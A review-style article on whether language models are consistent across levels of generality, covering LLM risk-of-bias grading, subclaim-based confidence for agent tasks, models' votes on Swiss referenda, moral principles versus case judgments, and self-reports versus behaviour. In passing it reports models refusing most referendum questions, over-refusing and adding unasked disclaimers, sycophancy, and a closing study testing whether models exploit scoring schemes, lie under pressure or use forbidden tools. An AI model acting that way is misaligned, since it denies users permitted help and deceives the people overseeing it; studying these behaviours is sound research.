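| Step | Consistent items | Assessments with every item consistent |
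|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 98.88% | 88.99% |
| Domain ratings | 87.61% | 46.75% |
| Overall rating | 99.64% | 99.64% |
| All three steps | | 45.13% |

Huang and colleagues compare two different measures when they describe the drop from 98.88% to 45.13% as a catastrophic compounding of errors. The higher figure is a rate per question, while the lower one is the share of assessments with no deviation at any step. Each assessment has 16 steps where a deviation can occur: ten conditional questions, five domain ratings and an overall rating.

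### What one weak domain explains

Gemini's domain ratings were much less consistent in one domain than in the other four.

| Domain | Ratings that match the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | 95.13% |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 58.48% |
| Missing outcome data | 87.91% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 97.47% |
| Selection of the reported result | 99.10% |

If inconsistencies in different domains were independent, the share of assessments with none would be

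0.9513 × 0.5848 × 0.8791 × 0.9747 × 0.9910 ≈ 0.472,

which is close to the observed 46.75%. The same calculation gives 26% for GPT 5.1 and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose observed rates were 28% and 32%.

Most of Gemini's overall inconsistency comes from the treatment domain, where its consistency rate is 58.48%. An assessment has to be consistent in every domain, so the overall rate can't exceed that figure. If Gemini had been perfectly consistent in the treatment domain and no better in the others, the product of the domain rates would have been about 81%.

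The other two steps add few inconsistent assessments. Gemini produced 554 usable assessments, and the published percentages correspond to 259 that were consistent in all five domains and 250 that were consistent at every step. So 304 assessments were inconsistent at some step, and 295 of those had at least one inconsistent domain rating.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that errors on the questions lead to errors in the ratings, and the counts give that some support. Of the 61 assessments in which Gemini skipped or answered a conditional question wrongly, at least 52 also had an inconsistent domain rating (85%), compared with at most 243 of the other 493 (49%). But a confusing trial report could cause both problems without one causing the other.

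The number of questions in each assessment is enough to give weaker models very low scores. Llama 3.3 70B handled 68.18% of the conditional questions correctly, but it never got all ten right in one assessment. Even if its errors were independent, it would have done so only about 2% of the time.

### Applying a rule the prompt leaves out

In the published examples, a model answers a domain's questions and rates the domain in the same response. The judge models in the previous section were almost perfectly consistent within a response, but they only had to notice whether any rule was broken. RoB 2's decision maps have many branches, and the published prompts leave them out, apart from hints in two of the questions, so a model has to recall the maps from training. Some of its ratings may be inconsistent because it never learned the map, much as some models name a bird correctly without knowing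 its order.

The final step is easier. The prompt for the overall rating supplies the five domain ratings, and every model chose the worst of them at least 94% of the time.

A program can make the domain ratings consistent by applying the map to the model's answers instead of using the ratings the model gives directly. Huang and colleagues compared both sets of ratings with experts' ratings. Using the map raised accuracy from 67.9% to 70.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36.8% to 57.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, but by less than half a percentage point for GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2.

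Another set of counts in the paper gives the opposite result. Gemini's direct rating was right and its derived rating wrong in 635 cases, and the reverse was true in only 170, which would make the direct ratings about 17 points more accurate. These counts also conflict with the consistency scores. If the two kinds of rating matched 87.61% of the time, they differed in about 343 of 2,769 cases, but by these counts they differed in at least 805. The accuracy figures are at least compatible with the consistency scores, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

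### When the linking rule is wrong

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini rated four domains "some concerns" and one "low", then rated the overall risk "high". Huang and colleagues call this a severe violation because the worst domain rating was only "some concerns".

RoB 2 allows an overall rating of "high" even when no single domain is rated "high". According to Cochrane's (2018) workshop slides on the tool, a trial is rated "high" overall if it is rated "high" in any domain, or if it has "some concerns" in several domains "in a way that substantially lowers confidence in the result". Huang and colleagues mention the second route when they introduce RoB 2, but their score leaves it out. The experts rated the same trial "some concerns" overall, but they had concerns about only two domains. Gemini may have misjudged the other two, which would be a problem of accuracy, not consistency.

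The paper also defines a violation in two ways. Its formal description of the problem counts an overall rating as a structural violation only if it is less severe than the worst domain rating, but the formula behind the 99.64% requires the two to match exactly. The table compares these definitions with RoB 2's own rule, excluding overrides that a reviewer has justified.

| Domain ratings | Overall rating | Exact match | Only underrating counts | RoB 2 |
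|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four "some concerns", one "low" | High | Violation | Allowed | Allowed if the concerns together are serious enough |
| One "high", four "low" | Some concerns | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Five "low" | High | Violation | Allowed | Violation |

The exact-match definition is too strict in the top row, and the underrating definition is too lenient in the bottom row. A better check would require the overall rating to equal the worst domain rating, except that it would also accept "high" when two or more domains raise some concerns. A person would still have to read the model's reasons to decide whether an escalation was justified.

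The choice barely affects Gemini 3.1 Pro's end-to-end score. Only two of its overall ratings did not match, so accepting both would raise the score from 45.1% to at most 45.5%. The choice could matter more for comparing models on the final step. Gemini 3 Flash had 36 mismatches and GPT 5.1 had 24, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many were escalations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models scored 100%, so they never escalated. A model trained on this score would learn to avoid a judgment that RoB 2 leaves open to reviewers.

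An error in the map for the treatment domain would have a much larger effect. In another example, Gemini answered that participants and carers knew who was receiving which treatment, that no departures from the intended treatment arose because of the trial, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the risk "low". Huang and colleagues count this as inconsistent because their map gives "some concerns". The concern is hard to identify, because this domain covers departures from treatment and Gemini had found none. If the map is too strict here, some of the apparent inconsistency comes from the benchmark.

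Other evidence supports the map. In this domain, the ratings derived from Gemini's answers agreed with the experts 67.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for its direct ratings, and the paper's conflicting counts point in the same direction. This does not settle whether the map is right, because the experts may have been stricter than the tool requires.

### Splitting the claim that a task is finished

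RoB 2 at least gives reviewers a fixed list of domains. There is usually no such list for the work of an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. When an agent reports that it has finished, its user needs to know how likely the report is to be true.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, by King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), has a second model write the list. Suppose an agent has to fix a function that leaves out the last number when it calculates an average, so that 1, 2 and 3 average 1.5 instead of 2. The method works as follows:

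1. A model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into subclaims, such as "the reported bug is resolved" and "the change introduced no new defects". Each subclaim should be necessary, and together they should be sufficient. The model can split them further or restate them for the task, for example as "the loop processes every number exactly once".
2. The model searches the record of the agent's work for evidence about each final subclaim. It labels the evidence as supporting the subclaim, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
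3. In a separate call for each final subclaim, a model estimates the probability that it is true.
4. A program multiplies the probabilities.

If the two subclaims in the example had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, the estimate for the whole task would be 0.76. Claim-by-claim checks of long answers also split a text into parts, but they usually report the share of claims that pass, whereas here a single false subclaim means the task has failed.

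Many small doubts can therefore add up to a large one. In one of the paper's cases, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance by creating a case, linking a survey and sending a notification, among other steps. The subclaims about these steps had probabilities of 0.93 to 0.96, but their product was 0.71. Further subclaims about company policy and the integrity of the records reduced the estimate to 0.58, although the agent had succeeded.

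Multiplying the subclaims' probabilities gives the exact probability of success only if the subclaims are independent given the agent's record. For six subclaims with probabilities of 0.95 each, the product is 0.74. Without independence, the probability of success could be anywhere from 0.70, if no two subclaims ever fail together, to 0.95, if they always fail together. When subclaims overlap, multiplying counts the same doubt more than once and tends to make the estimate too low.

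### Better calibrated, but weak at spotting failures

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by three agents, covering software repairs, office work and a set of long, varied tasks. The table compares the method with directly asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how confident it was that the agent had succeeded. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the runs into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and success rate. The ranking score is the probability that a successful run gets a higher confidence than a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

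| | Software repairs | Office work | Long, varied tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' success rate | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Calibration error, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error, subclaims | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Ranking, asked directly | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Ranking, subclaims | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The method greatly reduced overconfidence but did little to separate successes from failures, and on software repairs it separated them less well than the direct question did. Its Brier scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 also suggest weak separation, since a forecaster who gave every run the average success rate would have scored about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. Matching that forecaster is an achievement because the method did not know the average rates, but a user deciding whether to trust a particular run needs more than the average.

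In a smaller test, a model that saw all the subclaims and evidence but gave a single overall confidence had a calibration error of 0.35. Estimating a probability for each subclaim separately and multiplying the results reduced the error to 0.10. On office tasks in that test, multiplying the probabilities gave an error of 0.13, while averaging them gave 0.51, because several safe subclaims can keep the average high even when one is doubtful. However, averaging was slightly better at ranking, with a score of 0.71 against 0.67.

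Multiplying might help only because it lowers confidence that was already too high. King and colleagues tested something close to this by fitting one correction for each method on tasks with known outcomes. The correction reduced the direct question's calibration error to 0.16 on office work and 0.14 on the long, varied tasks, so general overconfidence accounted for much of its original error there. With the same kind of correction, the subclaim method's error was lower, at 0.07 and 0.06. On software repairs, the correction slightly increased the error of both methods.

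### Subclaims that do not cover the whole

The product of the subclaims' probabilities can estimate the probability of success only if the subclaims include everything the task requires. King and colleagues therefore give the model a written definition of success for each kind of task. For software repairs, success means that the agent meets every stated or implied requirement and breaks nothing that worked before. The model still has to work out what those requirements are.

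To check the results, three judge models examined a sample of 300 graphs (trees of subclaims with their evidence). In Qwen's graphs for software repairs, the subclaims fully covered the claim above them in 67% to 82% of splits, depending on the judge, compared with 92% to 99% in GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs. Qwen also added conditions that the task did not require. In its graphs for office work, the judges considered only 42% to 64% of the subclaims necessary.

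Missing conditions and unnecessary conditions change the estimate in opposite directions. If a task has three independent requirements, each met with probability 0.9, the probability of success is about 0.73. Leaving one out raises the estimate to 0.81, and adding an unnecessary fourth with the same probability lowers it to 0.66.

Qwen's missing subclaims may have partly offset the effect of its unnecessary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs covered the tasks better, but its estimates were less well calibrated than Qwen's on all three sets of tasks. On office work, the success rate was 39%. Qwen's average confidence was also 39%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's was 15%. The judges found more overlap between GPT-5.6 Sol's subclaims, which could explain some of its underconfidence. If Qwen's errors did offset each other, adding the missing subclaims without removing the unnecessary ones could make its estimates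 worse.

Missing evidence can do as much harm as a missing subclaim. In one office task, an agent tried to create a support case with a status the system did not allow. After the system rejected it, the agent corrected the status and finished the task. The graph recorded the rejected attempt but not the correction, so the subclaim about following company policy received a probability of 0.10. Two other subclaims had probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93, but the estimate for the whole task was 0.08.

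A user who sees that estimate can trace it to the policy subclaim, find the correction in the agent's record and overrule the result. A missing requirement is harder to catch because the graph has no low number to investigate.

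## Political and moral principles and concrete decisions

Someone can believe that the state should protect the climate and still vote against a climate bill because of its cost, deadline or side effects. No decision map like RoB 2's turns a political principle into a vote. Studies of models' politics have nevertheless relied mainly on general questionnaires, which usually place models left of centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether that result holds for real Swiss referenda.

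### Two ways to place a model among the parties

Switzerland's six main parties, ordered roughly from left to right, are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, The Centre, the FDP (a centre-right liberal party) and the Swiss People's Party.

The first test used Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. Its questionnaire for the 2023 election has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Each model read a question in German with arguments for and against, then answered "yes" (100), "rather yes" (75), "rather no" (25) or "no" (0). Barmettler left out eight questions about dividing up a budget and compared 66 models with 184 members of parliament on the other 67. The agreement score is

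100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²).

On a single question, the agreement score is 94 for "yes" and "rather yes", 75 for "rather yes" and "rather no", and 0 for "yes" and "no".

The second test used 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave them to nine leading models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the questions in the main version, so the comparison with Smartvote covers only the other eight. In that version, a model read a short official summary in German and answered yes or no. A model's agreement with a party is the share of referenda where its answer matched the party's official recommendation.

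### From the left to the centre

Even on the Smartvote questionnaire, the models were only moderately left-wing. All 66 clustered to the left of parliament's average position. Their agreement with the parties generally fell from left to right, but 37 models broke this pattern, most often by agreeing most with the Green Liberals. On a map that Barmettler built from the politicians' answers, the models' average position was closest to the Green Liberals and The Centre.

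The table shows how the eight models' answers changed between the tests. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right, and +1 would mean that it rose with every step.

| Average for eight models | Smartvote | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a party's place from left to right and agreement with it | −0.77 | 0.34 |
| Preferred party out of the Social Democrats and The Centre | Social Democrats, by 4 points | The Centre, by 22 points |

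The correlation must have risen for all eight models, because a p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test can give with eight, requires every change to be in the same direction. Five models switched from agreeing most with the Social Democrats or the Greens to agreeing most with The Centre. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most with the Green Liberals in both tests. Agreement fell for every party, partly because yes-or-no answers do not allow partial agreement, but it fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats and by only 6 for the FDP.

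A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right in the referenda (correlation −0.25, not significant). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With eight models, only a correlation of about 0.74 or more would have been significant, and the models' Smartvote positions varied too little to predict much.

### Voting no in both directions

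Grok 4.20 voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referenda and Mistral Large in only 8. Barmettler classified 23 of the proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Neither difference is significant, so the models seem to have rejected change in general, whether progressive or conservative.

A model that always voted no would agree with each party as often as that party recommended a no, so its position among the parties would not reflect its politics. Barmettler suggests that a milder tendency to vote no out of caution could explain the overall shift, because left-wing parties recommend change more often. But the other six models also shifted, even though they voted yes in 45% to 65% of the referenda, so a blanket preference for no can't be the whole explanation.

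Language had a large effect on some models. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. It gave the same answer in all four national languages for only half of the referenda, while GPT-5.4 did so for 98%. A translation is a kind of rewording, so a single German prompt is a poor measure of Mistral's position. Barmettler asked the Smartvote questions only in German, so the effect of language on those answers is unknown.

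### What else differed between the tests

Barmettler's title suggests that models are progressive about principles but centrist about real decisions. The same models do get different placements on the two tests, but the tests also differ in ways other than generality, so the results don't show that generality is the reason.

| | Smartvote | Referenda, main version |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 67 policy questions | 48 other proposals |
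| Wording | A question | A title and an official summary |
| Arguments for and against | Included | Left out |
| Answers | Four options | Yes or no |
| Comparison | Politicians' own answers | Parties' recommendations |
| Known results | None | Many results published before the models' release |

The tests may not differ much in generality. A national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month is a specific proposal, and a model's answer to that Smartvote question doesn't show whether the model accepts any principle behind it.

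Counterarguments probably aren't the cause, since the prompts included them in the test where the models leaned left. Barmettler also tested the models on versions of the referenda with more background and with both sides' arguments. Each model gave the same answer across the versions for 81% to 96% of the referenda.

Changing from four options to two can in principle reverse the direction of the results, although Barmettler argues that it can't. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to ten questions. Party A answers "rather yes" to five and "rather no" to five, while party B answers "yes" to six and "no" to four. On the graded score, the model agrees more with A (87.5 against 73.8), but if everyone had to answer yes or no, it would agree more with B (60% against 50%). This could explain the Swiss result only if the left-wing parties gave more moderate answers than the centrist ones, but Barmettler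 notes that centrist politicians are the ones who tend to give moderate answers.

A more serious problem is that the models may have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referenda, perhaps for this reason. Barmettler argues that memorization would not affect the comparison with parties, but a model that reproduced every result would agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side. If The Centre won more often than the Social Democrats, the model would look centrist without evaluating any proposals. Agreement with the result was not significantly lower for referenda held after a model's release, but for two of the models this check uses only eight votes each.

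The mix of topics in a test also affects a model's overall political score, because a model can be left-wing on one issue and right-wing on another. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 models on American survey questions, bills from Congress and Supreme Court cases. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. The overall score is an average of such answers. A model that scores −1 on healthcare and +1 on policing would average −0.5 on a test with three healthcare questions for every policing question, and +0.5 on a test with the reverse mix.

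Aldahoul and colleagues also found that a model's position depended on the test. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models on the survey questions and among the most conservative on the bills. These American results support Barmettler's warning about relying on one test. But they don't isolate the effect of generality either, because the models answered the survey questions as a voter and the bills as a member of Congress, and the researchers compared them with different groups of people on each test.

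### A test that changes only generality

A fairer test would ask about the same policy at several levels and keep everything else fixed:

1. Choose referenda that the parties have taken a position on but that have not yet taken place, so that no model can remember the result.
2. Write three questions about each policy, such as whether the state should do more for low earners, whether there should be a national minimum wage, and whether to pass a bill that sets it at 4,000 francs and states the cost to employers.
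3. Use the same language, answer options and prompt length at every level, and ask each question both with and without arguments.
4. Word half of the questions so that "yes" means keeping the current policy.
5. Ask every question in separate calls and in several wordings, and subtract the rewording noise, as Potash did for probabilities.
6. Put the same questions to politicians or voters from each party.

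If the models supported bills less than the principles behind them for both left-wing and right-wing policies, they would be cautious about change. If they did so only for left-wing policies, they would be moving towards the centre. The people's answers are needed for comparison because bills usually attract more objections than principles do. If Social Democrats also supported their party's bills less than its principles, a model that did the same would not be unusual.

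### Values in short and long answers

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* compared the values a model favours in a brief decision with those it puts first in a long discussion. It used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of values for each action. In one, Emma has to decide whether to make her health status public. The values listed for disclosure include honesty, courage and compassion, and those listed for silence are privacy and independence.

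For the short answers, a model chose one action. The researchers then rated 301 values with a method developed for team video games. If the model chose disclosure, the values on that side counted as the winning team and their ratings rose. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most, and GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. If privacy first appeared in the second of ten arguments in one answer and the sixth of ten in another, its average position was 0.4. A lower number meant a stronger preference.

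The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated in all five model families, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Versions trained to follow instructions and human preferences were somewhat more consistent than the original models. Among the long answers, preferences from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched those from 5.

Part of the mismatch could come from the measurements. A model's choice of action shows which option it preferred, but not which of the values supporting that option mattered. The long answers also varied when the researchers sampled them repeatedly, which limits how strongly their scores can correlate with any other measure. For example, if the long-answer and short-answer scores had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, even identical underlying preferences would produce a correlation of only about 0.63 (√(0.5 × 0.8)).

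The researchers also measured how specific the arguments were by counting the steps from an argument's main point to its most detailed support. Models tended to give less specific arguments for the values they preferred, so a detailed argument for a value is not a sign that the model favours it. Some arguments for less favoured values were longer because they included a rebuttal. When Qwen2-7B argued for avoiding conflict, for example, it added that doing so might erode respect and trust, which it rated higher.

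### Rating a principle and judging a case

Psychologists have two standard tests based on moral foundations theory that differ in generality. The theory traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items about general considerations and principles. For example, respondents rate how relevant "whether or not someone acted unfairly" is to right and wrong. The Moral Foundations Vignettes describe particular acts, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in a final exam, and respondents rate how wrong each one is.

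In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about the importance of different moral concerns and 68 vignettes describing violations of them. Each conversation included both tests, in either order, and the researchers analysed 189 valid conversations with GPT-4 and 158 with Claude. People who rate a concern as important also tend to judge violations of it more harshly, and their questionnaire scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation in their judgments of the vignettes. Across the models' conversations, the scores explained less than 8% of the variation for most concerns and about 10% at most, which the researchers called hypocrisy.

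The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because it treats each conversation as a different person. People differ in their values, but conversations with one model may differ mainly by chance. Suppose a model always rates both the importance of fairness and the wrongness of cheating at about 4 out of 5, and random sampling moves each rating slightly and independently. Its principles and judgments agree in every conversation, but neither rating explains any of the variation in the other.

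Answers to related items within each test tended to rise and fall together, so the conversations differed systematically and not only by chance. These systematic differences mostly did not carry over from one test to the other. They could reflect changing values, or just a habit of giving high or low numbers throughout a list. Claude's higher scores for purity predicted harsher judgments of every kind of violation, including unfairness and disloyalty, which looks more like general severity than the effect of a specific principle.

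Comparing different models would avoid this problem. If one model rates loyalty higher than another does, it should also judge disloyalty more harshly. *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave both tests to five models but scored the answers against people's average ratings and did not check whether each model's principles matched its judgments. Some later studies, including *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), used only the vignettes.

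Two studies from 2026 come closer to a replication, although they use a different questionnaire, the PVQ-40, which measures ten basic values through short descriptions of people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared questionnaire answers with decisions in realistic scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32 for models and only somewhat higher, 0.41, for people.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave ten models the questionnaire and then scenarios in which they had to choose between two values. In the scenarios, the models generally gave less weight to abstract values concerned with society as a whole and more to practical values concerned with the individual or with relationships. This resembles the Swiss result, but the answer format changed here too. A model can rate equality and loyalty as equally important on a questionnaire,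 but it has to pick one when a scenario forces a choice between them.

### When a principle may yield

The argument for calling a mismatch between principles and decisions inconsistent is that a principle is of little use if it doesn't guide decisions. People may use a model's stated principles to predict how it will judge a case. Nunes and colleagues imagine a person who believes only equal opportunity and rewarding merit matter morally, but who firmly opposes inheritance tax. Large inheritances undermine both principles, so the person seems not to mean what they claim. The example works because the person treats the principles as nearly absolute. Someone who also values a family's freedom to pass on its savings could oppose the tax without contradiction.

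Most principles are of this second kind. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that when values conflict, more than one response can be legitimate. Even scenarios written to test a single value can involve others. One vignette describes a man who secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant. A model that values loyalty might still excuse him because it also values an honest vote. Kirgis found that models judged disloyalty less harshly than people did, and suggests this may be because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value.

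Exceptions to a principle still have to be consistent with one another. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (*Incoherent by Design?*, 2026) point out that the main moral theories all require that a person's commitments not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. They asked three small open models about the same scenario in different framings and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. However, some framings also shifted the moral tension slightly, so some of the differences in the answers may have been justified.

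An investigator can test an exception by changing the fact that is supposed to justify it. Suppose a model answers that people should keep their promises, but also that a woman may miss a lunch she promised a friend in order to take an injured stranger to hospital. If the stranger is uninjured and only wants company, the model should answer that she should go to the lunch. If the lunch is with a colleague instead of a friend, the original answer should stay the same. A model that lets her miss the lunch in every version isn't making an exception for emergencies. If its answer changes when the friend is replaced with a colleague, the answer depends on something the principle doesn't mention.

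A model's choices are better evidence of the principles it applies than its own explanation is. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas and found that some justified their choices with principles more sophisticated than the reasoning those choices reflected.

The same method would work for the referenda. If a model supports a minimum wage in general but rejects a bill, citing its cost to employers, an investigator can lower the cost and ask again. If the model still rejects the bill when it would cost employers almost nothing, cost was not the reason.

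## What a model says of itself in general and in particular cases

Models also make broad claims about themselves, such as "I am cautious". Researchers call such claims self-reports and compare them with answers at two more specific levels. The table gives an example about caution at each of the three levels. Its two statements come from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), and the last row is invented.

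| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Trait rating | The model agrees with "I see myself as someone who is cautious" |
| Prediction for a described situation | It agrees with "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully" |
| Response in that situation | It turns over 20 of the game's 32 cards, some of which lose points |

It isn't clear that these answers conflict. Turning over 20 cards is careful if only one card loses a few points, and reckless if ten cards lose a lot. A model could also be cautious in general but bold in a game where nothing is at stake. If the model had predicted that it would turn over about six cards, the linking rule would be much stricter, because a tester could compare that prediction with the number it actually turned over.

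### From general statements to dilemmas

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) linked trait ratings to behaviour by building dilemmas from the rated statements. They took statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and reworded them as claims about the advice a model gives, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented".

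A language model then wrote 16 dilemmas for each of 155 statements. Each dilemma had one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. For the statement about the future, a user might ask whether to put savings into a pension or spend them on a year of travel. After three people checked every dilemma, 2,262 remained. Ten people chose the better action in each.

The researchers scored 25 models at both levels:

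- **Ratings.** A model rated its agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.
- **Choices.** A model wrote 20 short replies to each dilemma, with instructions to recommend exactly one action. A judge model matched each reply to an action. If 14 of the 20 replies recommended the impulsive action, the model scored 70% for impulsiveness on that dilemma.

The main comparison used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of the people agreed, because a clear-cut case may be a justified exception to the statement.

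All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results are less contradictory than they sound, because the middle of the rating scale doesn't correspond to choosing the impulsive action half the time. Most people would agree that one should think before acting, but the researchers kept only dilemmas that divided people, which selected for cases with good reasons to act at once. Someone could give that principle the highest rating and still choose the impulsive action in half of those cases.

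Comparing models with one another avoids this problem, since they were all given the same statements and dilemmas. Their ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also looked at each model separately, to see whether it followed the statements it rated highly more often than the others. For several traits, higher ratings went with lower behavioural scores. The researchers take this as a sign that the ratings don't predict behaviour, and warn against reading it as a stable inverse relationship. The design of the dilemmas may have contributed to the pattern. Both actions had to be plausible, so a statement that is easy to accept in general needed a strong reason against it in each dilemma.

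### Self-ratings and human observers

Questionnaires written for people may also measure traits that don't describe how language models differ. To rule this out, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses 300 new items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Answers to 100 of the items formed five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity.

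The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Judge models scored all 2,500 replies on the same five traits, and human raters scored 300 of them. The table shows how closely the rankings of the 25 models agreed.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
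| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Guardedness is the most informative row. Human ratings were noisy, but on this trait they were reliable enough that their correlation with the self-reports could have been as high as about 0.78. The observed correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

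Verbosity was a partial exception, but with only 25 models, the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Contreras also included scenario items, in which a model read a user's request and predicted its own behavior by picking the reply it would be most likely to give. The resulting rankings of the models were almost unrelated to those from the trait ratings on the same dimensions (average correlation −0.067). Some of this mismatch could be noise, since each dimension had only five scenarios. But a model's trait scores from its first 15 runs predicted its scores from the next 15 almost perfectly, so a model can describe itself consistently in one format and differently in another.

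On responsiveness, self-reports agreed more closely with the judge models (0.53) than with people (0.18). The evidence for this difference is a single statistical test that only just reached significance. If the difference is real, a researcher who checked self-reports only against judge models would trust the self-reports too much.

### More detailed questions and separate sessions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found little connection between personality ratings and behaviour. Only about 24% of the links tested between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

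But broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. Intentions to do a particular thing predict behaviour much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore tested whether more detailed questions would reveal a connection that had not appeared in the personality ratings.

Eleven models answered general personality items and detailed items about four tasks. Besides the card game, the tasks measured sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias in associating words with social groups. Each correlation compares one model's self-reports with its behaviour across 54 conditions. The conditions combined different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts with two versions of the questionnaire about opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains.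 A positive correlation means that a model's self-reports and behaviour moved together across these conditions. It doesn't show that a model that describes itself as careful plays more carefully than other models.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the detailed items correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for caution in the card game. The highest correlations for personality traits were only 0.06 to 0.07, so the extra detail brought a fairly small gain for caution.

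Some of these gains may come from the questionnaire still being in the context when the model did the task, so the researchers also ran the two in separate sessions. The last two columns of the table show how well a model's self-reports and its behaviour in one type of session matched those in the other.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same session | Self-report and behaviour, separate sessions | Self-reports across session types | Behaviour across session types |
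|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Only the correlation for sycophancy fell sharply when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The models still described their sycophancy in much the same way, but their behaviour changed. The correlation for honesty fell a little, and the changes for the card game and implicit bias were not statistically significant. The card game's correlation was already low, however, and at 0.12 in separate sessions it is too weak to be of much use.

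The averages also hide large differences between models. When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled each model's results across tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a significantly positive correlation in separate sessions.

In the case of implicit bias, a model's self-report can predict its behaviour but mislead anyone who takes it at face value. The more strongly a model reported intending to categorise people without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. The researchers count this as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal.

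Across 30 character descriptions, giving a model a character to play usually made its self-reports more stable between sessions, but it didn't restore the lost connection in any of the nine models that had failed in separate sessions. Han and colleagues similarly found that an instruction to be agreeable strongly raised a model's agreeableness ratings but had no significant effect on its sycophancy.

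### Questions about "you" and about AI assistants

A model's self-report may predict its behaviour without drawing on any knowledge of that particular model. Similarly, someone who has never timed their reactions can correctly predict that they will be slower after a sleepless night, because everyone's reactions are. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models' predictions about themselves rest on this kind of general knowledge.

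The study used nine tests of behaviour, including whether a model gives in to pushback, exploits a badly designed scoring scheme, lies under pressure or uses a forbidden tool. It covered nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 12 versions in total.

Each test has several conditions, which in the sycophancy test are academic subjects. After a model answers an exam question correctly, a user insists on a different answer, and the researchers record how often the model changes its answer. They then ask the model to predict this rate for each subject and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual rates.

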